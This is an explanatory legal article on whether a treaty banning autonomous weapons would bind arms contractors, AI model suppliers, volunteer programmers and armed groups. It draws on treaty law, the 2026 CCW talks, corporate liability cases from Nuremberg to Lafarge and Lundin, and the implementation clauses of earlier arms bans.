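# Whether a treaty banning military AI binds private companies and non-state developers

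## Military AI, the treaty talks and who builds the weapons

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks such as sifting intelligence, suggesting targets or running weapons that act without an operator. Around a hundred governments, the UN secretary-general and a large coalition of campaign groups want binding international rules for one part of it, autonomous weapons, and many of them want some of those weapons banned outright. Treaties are agreements between states, but many of the people who write the software and build the machines work for arms manufacturers, start-ups or AI laboratories, or work independently, and a few fight for armed groups. The question of whether and how a ban between governments applies to these people also arose with earlier treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions.

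### What a treaty is

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for making and interpreting treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, which must carry it out in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent, so a treaty ban cannot bind a government that stays out, however many others join.

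States usually join a treaty in two steps: a representative signs it, and the state later ratifies it. Signature shows that the state intends to join but does not normally commit it to the treaty's terms. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the formal act, often following a vote in the legislature, by which a state commits itself to the terms and tells the other states that it accepts the treaty as law. Many years can pass between the two steps. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and has never ratified it.

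Ratification does not take full effect until the treaty enters into force. Each treaty sets its own condition for this, usually a minimum number of ratifications. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which needed thirty, opened for signature in December 2008 and entered into force in August 2010. A state that has formally accepted a treaty in force is called a state party.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Each member state chooses which protocols to accept. Even if all 128 parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons, it would take effect only six months after twenty of them had separately consented, and it would bind only the states that had consented.

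The existing protocols include both bans and regulations. Protocol IV, of 1995, prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Protocol II allows landmines but limits where and how armies may lay them. Proposals for autonomous weapons combine the two approaches. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people. The ICRC would put limits on all other autonomous weapons.

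A political declaration is a public promise without legal force. The United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states later endorsed it. A government that departs from the declaration may embarrass itself, but it does not violate a treaty by doing so.

### Which weapons are autonomous

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally defines such a system, in its *Rolling text* (2025), as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human intervening in those tasks. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) has a shorter definition: weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The two are close enough that the ICRC,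 in a working paper of August 2026, called the group's version, as it then stood, workable and principled, and warned against narrowing it.

Both definitions depend on who picks the target. A drone that a pilot steers into a tank is not an autonomous weapon, however clever its stabilising software. It is one if the pilot only sends it to an area and the drone itself finds a vehicle, classifies it as hostile and dives. Many drones fall between these cases. The operator marks a target on a screen, and image recognition guides the drone over the last stretch in case jamming cuts the radio link. Because a human picked the target, the drone falls outside the definitions on an ordinary reading, but making it fully autonomous may take only a software update.

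Neither definition mentions AI. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late twentieth century, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then attacks the source. It needs no machine learning to do this. Most military AI, meanwhile, is not a weapon. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017, used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage for human analysts. Such software may affect who dies in a war more than any autonomous drone does, but it falls outside the definitions as long as people choose the targets and order the strikes. The Geneva talks therefore concern a much smaller class of technology than the phrase "military AI" covers.

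The broad definition also explains why informed people disagree about whether these weapons exist yet. The ICRC says they already exist and are spreading. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports civilian deaths from semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, but describes humans as still in control, though very remotely. ABC News's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. If the Harpy counts, these weapons have existed for decades, but machine-learning systems that hunt people are newer and less well documented.

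### Where the talks stand

CCW parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and set up the expert group in 2016. The group's last mandate, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) document, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and it deliberately left open what kind of instrument. A 2025 draft resolution at the UN General Assembly urged CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), called the report significantly watered down, though the report still left room for a decision in November.

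That decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argue, in JURIST's summary, that states did not design the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions. Some also make a moral argument. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is a line "that we cannot cross", and that better technology would not change this.

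The size of the majority depends on which position is counted. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of those, 66 were CCW parties, just over half of the 128. By the middle of the conference, the coalition counted 98 states, but this looser count covered those "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Reuters reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

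Russia and the United States took different positions in November, though commentators often treat both as the view that existing law is enough. Russia argued that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, already governs autonomous technology. It also objected to the agenda and to procedure. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions and, as NPR reported, proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. In October, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also cites two EU diplomats as saying that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules too. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

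The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block any text. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, followed the drafting closely. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 that had clear majority backing early in the week. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain. Overnight it shrank to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

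The parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. This is some progress, since the group may now draft an instrument, whereas the previous mandate only let it collect elements for one. The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a "significant step forward". But it is not a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW, a route Løvold also favours.

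No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and none is under formal negotiation in the CCW. Any claim about whom a ban would bind must therefore rest on general treaty law, draft texts and the record of bans on other weapons.

### Who builds the weapons

States still develop some military AI in their own laboratories. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the AI software that flew an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie in July 2023. Kratos, a private company, built the aircraft, and this mix of government and private work is common.

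Established arms manufacturers sell complete weapons, usually to governments and under government licence. They include Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy and is slightly unusual in being state-controlled, and Lockheed Martin and Rheinmetall, which answer to private shareholders. Over the past decade newer defence-technology firms have joined them, often with venture capital and a background in software. Helsing, founded in Germany in 2021, makes a strike drone called the HX-2. The company says the drone can search for and engage targets without a data link, while a human operator remains in charge of the critical decisions. Whether such a drone meets the CCW group's definition would depend on what the operator actually decides, which outsiders cannot easily check.

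Suppliers of general-purpose AI models do not sell weapons, and most of their customers are civilians, but their models are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. In December 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a partnership with Anduril, an American defence-technology firm, to apply OpenAI's models to systems that detect and respond to hostile drones.

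Some developers have no customers. Volunteers around the world maintain ArduPilot, free autopilot software that began as a hobby project, and Ukraine used it in the drones that struck Russian air bases in June 2025. ArduPilot steers an aircraft and does not choose targets, but volunteers could publish targeting software the same way.

Some armed groups build their own weapons. Since the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance forces have assembled attack drones from commercial and 3D-printed parts, generally flown by human pilots. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy for individuals, non-state actors and criminal groups to buy "or even to create". She named no case, and her claim is better taken as a warning about cheap parts and free software than as a report that the practice is common.

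### Five test cases

The five cases below isolate the differences between these developers. In each, a treaty in force prohibits states from developing, producing, transferring or using autonomous weapons that target people, and a "home state" has ratified it.

- Case A: the contractor. A private arms company in the home state builds the banned weapon under a contract with the home state's own defence ministry. The customer is the same government that accepted the ban.
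- Case B: the subsidiary. The contractor owns a second company, which it has incorporated in a state that never joined the treaty. The factory and the engineers are there, and local law permits the work. The parent company supplies money and perhaps designs.
- Case C: the model supplier. A company in the home state sells access to a general-purpose AI model, which most customers use for office work and programming. A weapons maker builds the model into a system that selects and attacks people. The supplier may have agreed to this, suspected it or known nothing.
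- Case D: the volunteer. A programmer living in the home state publishes free software that lets a cheap drone recognise people and attack them without a pilot. There is no contract, no payment and no particular recipient, and within a day copies exist in dozens of countries.
- Case E: the armed group. An organised force is fighting the home state's government and holds part of its territory. It buys civilian drones, installs the volunteer's software and uses the result in combat. The group had no seat at the negotiations, and the home state's police cannot enter the area where it works.

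## Whether a treaty can bind a company directly

International lawyers usually answer that it cannot, and their argument has three steps:

1. A treaty binds its parties.
2. Only states, and occasionally international organisations, become parties to arms treaties.
3. A company is neither, so an arms treaty gives it no direct obligation, meaning a duty that international law places on the company itself.

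The arms bans now in force do not bind companies directly. A company may still have an indirect obligation, a duty under national law that exists because a treaty requires the state to impose it. But the fact that companies are not parties to a treaty does not prove that it cannot bind them, because treaties in international criminal law have placed duties on non-parties since at least 1945. If earlier drafters merely chose not to bind companies, the drafters of a ban on autonomous weapons could choose differently.

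### The rule on third parties

The consent rule in Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) protects only a "third State", which the Convention defines as a state that is not a party to the treaty. The Convention does not mention companies. The rule exists because states are legally equal, so one group of governments cannot legislate for another. Companies are not the legal equals of states, since the statutes of the country where they operate bind them whether or not their directors agree.

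The exceptions to the rule also concern states and give a company no duties of its own. Under Article 35, an outside state can take on a treaty duty by accepting it expressly in writing. Article 38 leaves room for a treaty rule to become customary international law, which can bind a state that never ratified the treaty. Custom arises when states generally follow a practice and regard it as legally required. Lawyers widely hold, for example, that custom forbids every state to use chemical weapons.

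States and international organisations can become parties to treaties, but companies cannot. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) deals with treaties that international organisations join. The European Union, for instance, is a party to the UN protocol on illicit firearms. In 1952 Britain argued before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a kind of treaty between Iran and Britain. The court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. A company that signed an arms ban would likewise be making a public promise or, at most, a contract.

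A treaty may impose duties on a company that is not a party to it, depending on what the parties intended and wrote. In 1928 the ICJ's predecessor considered an agreement between Poland and the Free City of Danzig about the treatment of railway staff. The judges accepted that a treaty does not normally create rights and duties for private people, but said that the parties may intend to adopt rules "creating individual rights and obligations" that national courts can enforce. They found that Poland and Danzig had done so.

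Arms treaties are typically written as promises by "each State Party", and the GGE on LAWS draft, as it stood in December 2025, follows the same pattern. According to the draft, the laws of war impose obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines", which leaves out companies. Its prohibitions on use don't specify who is bound. Its clause on production provides that "States shall refrain from manufacturing" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, so a private factory has no duty of its own under this wording.

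### Individuals and international crimes

The Genocide Convention of 1948 is a treaty between states, yet Article IV requires punishment for anyone who commits genocide, including "private individuals". The duty to punish arguably still falls on governments, which Article V requires to pass the necessary laws. The Nuremberg judgment of 1946 is stronger evidence that a treaty's rules can bind individuals directly. The Hague Convention of 1907, on land warfare, addressed only states and prescribed no sentences, but the International Military Tribunal convicted Nazi leaders of war crimes for conduct that the convention prohibited. The judges wrote, "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". They were referring to states, but companies are abstract entities too, so the reasoning is difficult to extend to them.

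The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives the court jurisdiction only over "natural persons" (Article 25), meaning human beings, not companies. France proposed adding companies during the negotiations but dropped the idea, partly because many countries' own laws did not hold companies criminally liable. The ICC could therefore try the head of an arms company but not the company itself.

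The Rome Statute makes it a crime to use a few kinds of weapon, including poison, expanding bullets and, for states that have accepted a later amendment, blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons are not on the list, and the statute does not make it a crime to build a weapon of any kind. An executive would risk prosecution only for helping someone commit another crime, such as a deliberate attack on civilians.

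Lawyers disagree about what a person who assists a crime must have known or wanted. Article 25 covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, including by providing the means. A manufacturer who knows what the buyer intends but is indifferent to it, and sells only for profit, may not have that purpose. Other international tribunals have generally accepted knowledge as enough. Knowledge is also enough under a separate clause of Article 25, which covers contributing to the crimes of a group with a common purpose.

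The trials of German industrialists after 1945 remain the main precedents for arms suppliers.

| Trial | Defendants | Main charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B (British military court, Hamburg, 1946) | Bruno Tesch, owner of a pest-control firm; Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher; a technician, Joachim Drosihn | Supplying poison gas to concentration camps, knowing that it would kill prisoners | Death sentences for Tesch and Weinbacher, both carried out; acquittal for Drosihn |
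| IG Farben (US military tribunal, Nuremberg, 1947–48) | 23 directors and managers of the chemical group | Aggressive war, plunder, slave labour and mass murder | 13 convictions for plunder, slave labour or both, with prison terms of up to eight years; 10 acquittals |
| Krupp (US military tribunal, Nuremberg, 1947–48) | Alfried Krupp and 11 other officials of the steel and arms firm | Aggressive war, plunder and slave labour | 11 convictions and one acquittal; 12 years and loss of all property for Krupp, whom the US authorities released in 1951 and whose property they returned |

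Krupp had armed Germany for decades, but the tribunal dismissed the charge of aggressive war. The convictions were for plunder and the treatment of workers, not for making guns for the government. Zyklon B was a legal pesticide, so that case depended on whether the defendants knew what the SS was doing with it. Even knowledge might not have been enough to convict Drosihn, because the court's legal adviser told its members that a subordinate with no power to influence or prevent the deliveries could not be guilty. The IG Farben directors had a stake in a company that distributed the same gas, but the tribunal acquitted them on that point because it found no proof that they knew of the killings.

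IG Farben itself was not on trial, but the judges wrote that companies as well as people could violate the law of occupation by seizing property. Supporters of corporate liability often cite this passage, and they also point out that the Allies had already confiscated the group and ordered its break-up. However, no court had convicted the company, and an occupying power dismantling a defeated enemy's industry is a poor model for enforcing a treaty in peacetime.

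The closest modern parallel to a weapons supplier is Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader who sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of a chemical used to make mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes because the Iraqi government had used the gas against Iranians and Kurds. His final sentence was sixteen and a half years. The court applied Dutch law and did not need a treaty addressed to traders.

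### Lafarge and Lundin

More recently, prosecutors have charged companies as well as their managers. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the French cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism and violating sanctions. According to Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), the company had paid nearly €5.6 million to Islamic State and two other armed groups in 2013 and 2014 to keep a Syrian plant running. The plant belonged to a subsidiary, but the court held the French parent company responsible. It rejected the defence that the groups had extorted the money, because Lafarge could have closed the plant.

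The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum for the terrorism offence. It also imposed a €4.57 million sanctions fine, which Lafarge must pay jointly with four former executives. Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, was sentenced to six years in prison and Christian Herrault, the former deputy, to five. Both went to jail immediately. Kiefer and Lavite, who work for the two organisations behind the case, report in *An unprecedented verdict* (2026) that eight individuals were convicted alongside the company. Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty* (2026) notes that the verdict is not final, and several defence lawyers have announced appeals.

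A French court convicted Lafarge for its part in a foreign war, but it applied French law, which already made companies criminally liable. A separate investigation, still open, is more relevant to whether international law binds companies directly, because it concerns complicity in crimes against humanity, an international crime. France's highest court allowed that charge against Lafarge to stand in 2024, but any conviction would still come from a French court applying French rules on corporate liability.

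In Sweden's Lundin case, two former executives of Lundin Oil, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, are accused of complicity in war crimes in what is now South Sudan between 1999 and 2003. According to ThePrint, prosecutors say the company asked the Sudanese government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that this meant taking the area by force. The army and an allied militia then committed crimes against civilians. Both men deny the accusations. The prosecutor asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter, according to Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026).

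TRT World reported that prosecutors wanted the company, now called Orrön Energy, to pay a fine of 3 million kronor and forfeit 1.4 billion kronor in gains from the alleged crimes. They raised the confiscation claim to about 2.4 billion kronor in August 2023, and the company disputes both the claim and how it was calculated, according to Orrön Energy's *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat* (2023).

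Karpmyr (2026), in *Lundin-domen skjuts fram*, reports that the Stockholm court has postponed its judgment in the Lundin case from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027. The investigation began in 2010, and the trial took 253 hearing days. If the case is any guide, an executive who helps a government commit war crimes might wait two decades for a judgment, which must weaken the deterrent.

### Rules that address companies themselves

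The clearest example of a treaty regime that imposes duties on companies is the deep seabed mining regime under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994. Article 137 forbids any state or "natural or juridical person", a phrase that includes companies, from appropriating any part of the international seabed. A company may mine there only if a state party sponsors it and it signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The Authority can fine a contractor or cancel its rights, and disputes go to a special chamber of an international tribunal.

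The seabed mining regime shows that a treaty can deal with companies directly, but it would be hard to copy for weapons. Mining companies submit to the Authority because it can grant them a recognised right to mine. A ban on autonomous weapons would have no comparable licence to offer. Even mining companies can seek permission elsewhere. In April 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a seabed mining permit from the United States, which never joined the convention. Other subsidiaries of the firm were under contract to the Authority.

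An international court has also put companies on trial. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the UN set up to try those responsible for the 2005 killing of former prime minister Rafik Hariri, charged two Lebanese media companies with contempt in 2014 for revealing details of alleged confidential witnesses. The judges at first disagreed about whether the tribunal could try a company, but its appeals panel decided it could. The tribunal acquitted the broadcaster Al Jadeed, and in 2016 it convicted the publisher of the newspaper *Al-Akhbar* and fined it €6,000.

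That conviction is a narrow precedent. The appeals panel relied on a court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings and took account of Lebanese law, under which companies can be criminally liable. The tribunal had no general power to try companies for the offences it was created to judge, and it closed at the end of 2023.

The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would go much further. It would give a planned African court criminal jurisdiction over war crimes and other serious offences, and Article 46C would extend that jurisdiction to companies. Because no single employee may have known enough to be guilty, the court could treat a company as knowing something if the information existed within it, even when different employees held separate pieces. This would suit a weapons project in which one team writes the targeting software and another deals with the customer. But the protocol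 is not in force, because it needs fifteen ratifications and has very few.

National judges disagree about whether customary international law already binds companies. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled in a case against Shell that it did not. Canada's Supreme Court was more open to the idea in 2020, when it allowed Eritrean workers to proceed with a claim against the mining company Nevsun over alleged forced labour. The parties settled before a trial could resolve the question.

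An American case about the herbicide Agent Orange is closer to an arms contractor's situation. Vietnamese plaintiffs sued Dow, Monsanto and other companies that had made it for the US military. In 2005 the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, ruled that international law could apply to companies, but dismissed the claims because no rule clearly banned the herbicide when the military used it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2008. A clear treaty ban might remove that obstacle in a future case, but only in a country whose courts hear such claims.

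Governments have been negotiating a general treaty on business and human rights since 2014, in a working group of the UN Human Rights Council. An outline from 2017 included obligations for companies themselves, but the full drafts since 2018 have placed the duties on states, which would have to regulate companies and make them liable. News coverage and campaigners nevertheless often describe the treaty as binding companies. For example, Ríos (2026), in *Voces latinoamericanas reclaman tratado internacional contra abusos de las transnacionales*, writes of a treaty to oblige multinationals to assume their responsibilities.

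The talks are still some way from a finished text. In October 2025, negotiators worked through Articles 12 to 24 and discussed the chair's new wording for Articles 4 to 11, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights*. The latest session ran from 12 to 16 October 2026 (United Nations, *12th IGWG session on TNCs and OBEs*, 2026). The plan before the session was to agree a timetable and confirm that a new draft would follow in 2027, according to *UN Legally Binding Instrument* (2026) by CIDSE, a network of Catholic development organisations that supports a strong treaty.

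Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* (2026) reports a general perception that the negotiations may end in 2027. Shortly before the October session, CIDSE (2026) asked governments to put substance before speed. Even if governments finish in 2027, ratification will take longer. As currently designed, the treaty would give companies indirect obligations.

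### When a company's act counts as the state's

Because a ban binds the state, its effect on companies depends largely on when the state is responsible for what they do. The usual guide is a set of articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. By default, a state is responsible for the conduct of its officials and agencies but not of private people, even its own citizens. Four of the articles matter most for arms companies.

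- **Article 4** covers organs of the state, such as a ministry, a court or the army. Everything they do in an official capacity counts as the state's act, and this includes signing a commercial contract.
- **Article 5** covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A private security firm running a prison can qualify when it detains people. A railway company with police powers qualifies when it uses them, but not when it sells tickets.
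- **Article 8** covers private conduct on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11** covers private conduct that the state later adopts as its own. Iran became responsible for the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran in this way, after its leaders endorsed the students who had seized it in 1979.

The International Law Commission writes in its commentary on Article 5 that neither the government's share in a company nor the lack of executive control over it is decisive in attributing the company's conduct to the state. A state-owned arms factory therefore does not act for the state merely because the government holds the shares, though ownership may make it easier to prove that the government gave instructions.

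The standard for control under Article 8 is high. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' own violations as American acts. To do so, it would have had to find that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. By the same reasoning, a government that gives an arms start-up a research grant does not automatically become responsible for everything the start-up builds.

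Even when a company's conduct does not count as the state's, the state may be responsible for failing to prevent it. The duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop others from causing a prohibited harm. In the International Law Commission's embassy example, the host state is not responsible for a private mob's actions, but it is responsible for failing to protect the building or regain control of it.

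Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, and a state can meet it even if the harm occurs. The ICJ applied it in 2007 to the Srebrenica genocide. The court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent them, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew of the danger and did nothing. A government's duty therefore depends on what it knew or should have known, and on how much power it had to intervene. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber added that the standard can rise with the risk and change as technology develops. For autonomous weapons, a government might have to look more closely at a drone manufacturer than at a company selling office software.

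Under a clause of this kind in the December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, states "must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations" by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction. The clause does not mention companies. Most lawyers would read "persons" to include them, but the duty would still fall on the government.

### Case A: the contractor

In case A the home state's own defence ministry hires a private company to build one of the banned weapons.

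The state has violated the treaty. The ministry is a state organ, so ordering the weapon is the state's own act under Article 4. If the government argues that it only bought the weapon and the company produced it, the state is still responsible under Article 8 because the company was following the ministry's instructions. Article 5 probably doesn't apply, since building drones under contract is ordinary commercial work. The state also cannot use its procurement law or a vote in its parliament as a defence, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention rules out national law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty.

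The state would have to stop the programme and repair any harm, but these duties would be hard to enforce. Another party could take the state to the ICJ only if both had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the other parties could also respond to a serious violation by unanimously suspending the treaty, but suspension would free them to build the weapons the treaty bans.

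The company has not violated the treaty, even though its work counts as the state's act, because attribution makes the state responsible without giving the company treaty duties. The International Law Commission's articles cover only the responsibility of states and leave that of companies to other rules. No international criminal court now operating could try the company for building the weapon. It would be liable only if national law prohibited the work, and prosecutors would then be pursuing a company for filling their own government's order. In practice, a prosecution might require a change of government or a court independent enough to resist the ministry.

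Suppose instead that the ministry ordered a drone with a human operator, and the company secretly added a mode that selects and attacks people. The company was not following instructions when it added the mode, so Article 8 would probably not apply. The state's liability would depend on whether it had exercised due diligence, which would be hard to show if the ministry had never tested the software. If the ministry discovered the mode and then used it, the state would violate the treaty directly.

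The chief executive has committed no international crime by fulfilling the contract. That could change if the army used the weapon to attack civilians and the executive kept supplying it, knowing about the attacks. Tesch was executed and van Anraat imprisoned for supplying governments, so having a state as a customer is no defence. At the ICC, prosecutors might also have to prove that the executive wanted to help the crime and not merely to make money. The ICC could normally hear the case only if the executive's own state or the state where the attacks took place had accepted its jurisdiction, and if national authorities had failed to deal with the case properly.

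The same criminal rules apply to an engineer who wrote the code that recognises targets, but a conviction would be less likely. Many engineers know only their part of a system and have no say over who buys it. Drosihn's acquittal suggests that a court would look for real influence as well as knowledge. An engineer who deliberately adjusted the software to pick out civilians would have both, and could be more likely to be convicted than an executive who never learned what the adjustment did.

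## How the wording of a ban reaches companies through national law

In case A, the contractor risked prosecution for building the weapon only if national law prohibited the work. Arms treaties usually reach companies in this indirect way, in three steps:

1. A state that joins the treaty accepts a duty to forbid certain activities at home.
2. Its legislature passes a statute that applies to people and companies there.
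3. Officials enforce the statute by refusing licences or by prosecuting.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each party to pass criminal legislation, and Britain did so with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, shortly before ratifying the convention. Under the Act, no person may use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. "Person" in a British statute normally includes a company. If a firm in Britain made nerve gas, prosecutors would charge it under the Act and would not need to show that the convention bound it.

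In some countries, such as the Netherlands, courts can apply a ratified treaty without a separate statute. Prosecutors there still need a statute in practice, because arms treaties do not set sentences and criminal courts cannot punish conduct that was not an offence when it took place.

A licensing official can stop a sale before delivery without proving what the seller intended. EU member states, for example, must refuse an arms export licence if granting it would conflict with their treaty obligations. Companies that export without a licence risk prosecution. In February 2019 an Antwerp court convicted three Belgian companies of shipping isopropanol to Syria without export licences. Isopropanol is a common solvent and also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin, but prosecutors did not have to show that the companies wanted anyone to make sarin.

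### Four implementation clauses

Most modern arms bans contain an article on national implementation, meaning the laws, penalties and inspections a state uses to carry out the treaty at home. These articles share a purpose, but their wording varies more than one might expect.

| Treaty | What the state must do | Where the duty applies | Criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IV | "Prohibit and prevent" development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention | The state's territory, and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control | Not mentioned |
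| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | Prohibit "natural and legal persons" from any activity that the convention forbids to states | The state's territory and other places under its jurisdiction or control; also its human nationals anywhere | Required |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997), Article 9 | "Prevent and suppress" any activity that the convention forbids to states | Persons or territory under the state's jurisdiction or control | Required |
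| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), Article 9 | As in the Mine Ban Convention | As in the Mine Ban Convention | Required |

Only the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly covers companies, through the words "legal persons", but less explicit wording can also cover them. A duty to stop an activity anywhere on a state's territory covers a factory there whoever owns it, and lawyers would normally read "persons" in the two later conventions to include companies.

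The more important phrase is "any activity prohibited to a State Party", which appears in the chemical, landmine and cluster munitions clauses. Article 9 of the Mine Ban Convention, for example, requires each state to stop private persons from doing anything the treaty prohibits states from doing, such as producing landmines. A clause that only required states to suppress "violations" of the treaty would be weaker, because a private manufacturer could argue that it had not violated a treaty that did not bind it.

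The Biological Weapons Convention gets a similar result by repeating the forbidden acts in Article IV, although it leaves out transfer there. The convention does not mention criminal law, which allowed governments to delay making the acts crimes. The United States did not make private work on biological weapons a specific crime until 1990, fifteen years after ratifying, while Britain passed a statute in 1974, before it ratified.

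### Develop, produce, transfer or use

A ban on use alone leaves manufacturing legal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war, but governments and chemical firms legally went on making it for decades. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers prohibits use and transfer but not development or production, so a company could build such lasers for its own country's stockpile without conflicting with it. The chemical, landmine and cluster munitions conventions cover every stage from development to use. They also apply in peacetime, as Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) points out, and peacetime is when companies do most of their work.

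In a ban on autonomous weapons, each verb would cover different people. "Produce" covers a firm that combines software with a munition, but less clearly the firm that wrote the software. "Develop" covers engineers working long before a weapon exists. None of the four conventions defines "develop" or lists research among the forbidden acts, so negotiators would have to decide at what point a university project on recognising people from the air counts as developing a weapon.

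A ban on "transfer" is harder to apply to software than to landmines. Suppose a manufacturer legally exports a drone that needs a human operator. A year later, it sends the customer an update that lets the drone choose its own targets. No weapon crosses a border with the update. Unless the treaty defines transfer to include software, a prosecutor would have to rely on the ban on development or a ban on assistance.

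### Assist, encourage or induce

The chemical, landmine and cluster munitions conventions forbid a state to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans its parties from doing. Because their implementation clauses cover every prohibited activity, states must apply this rule to private people as well. A component maker or a design consultancy could therefore break national law without handling a finished weapon. "Anyone" also includes recipients in states that never joined. The equivalent wording in the Biological Weapons Convention is narrower. It covers assistance to states, groups of states and international organisations, but not to a private group, although the same article bans transfers "to any recipient whatsoever".

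Governments disagree about how much help is prohibited. In 2009 New Zealand made it an offence to provide money knowing that it will go into developing or producing cluster munitions. British ministers told Parliament the same year that the Convention on Cluster Munitions covered money contributing directly to manufacture, but not general finance for a company that also made other goods. On this view, a bank could lend to a diversified arms manufacturer as long as the loan did not pay for cluster munitions. The conventions also do not specify what a helper must know, so each legislature decides whether suspicion is enough.

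### Territory, nationality, jurisdiction or control

A state can easily legislate for its own territory, but a company can move its work abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to its nationals anywhere in the world, but only to "natural persons", which excludes companies. If a chemist from a state party makes nerve gas in a country outside the convention, the chemist's home state must have a law against it. That law need not cover the company that employs the chemist, even if the company is registered in the same state. States may go further, and Britain's 1996 Act applies to British-registered companies wherever they operate.

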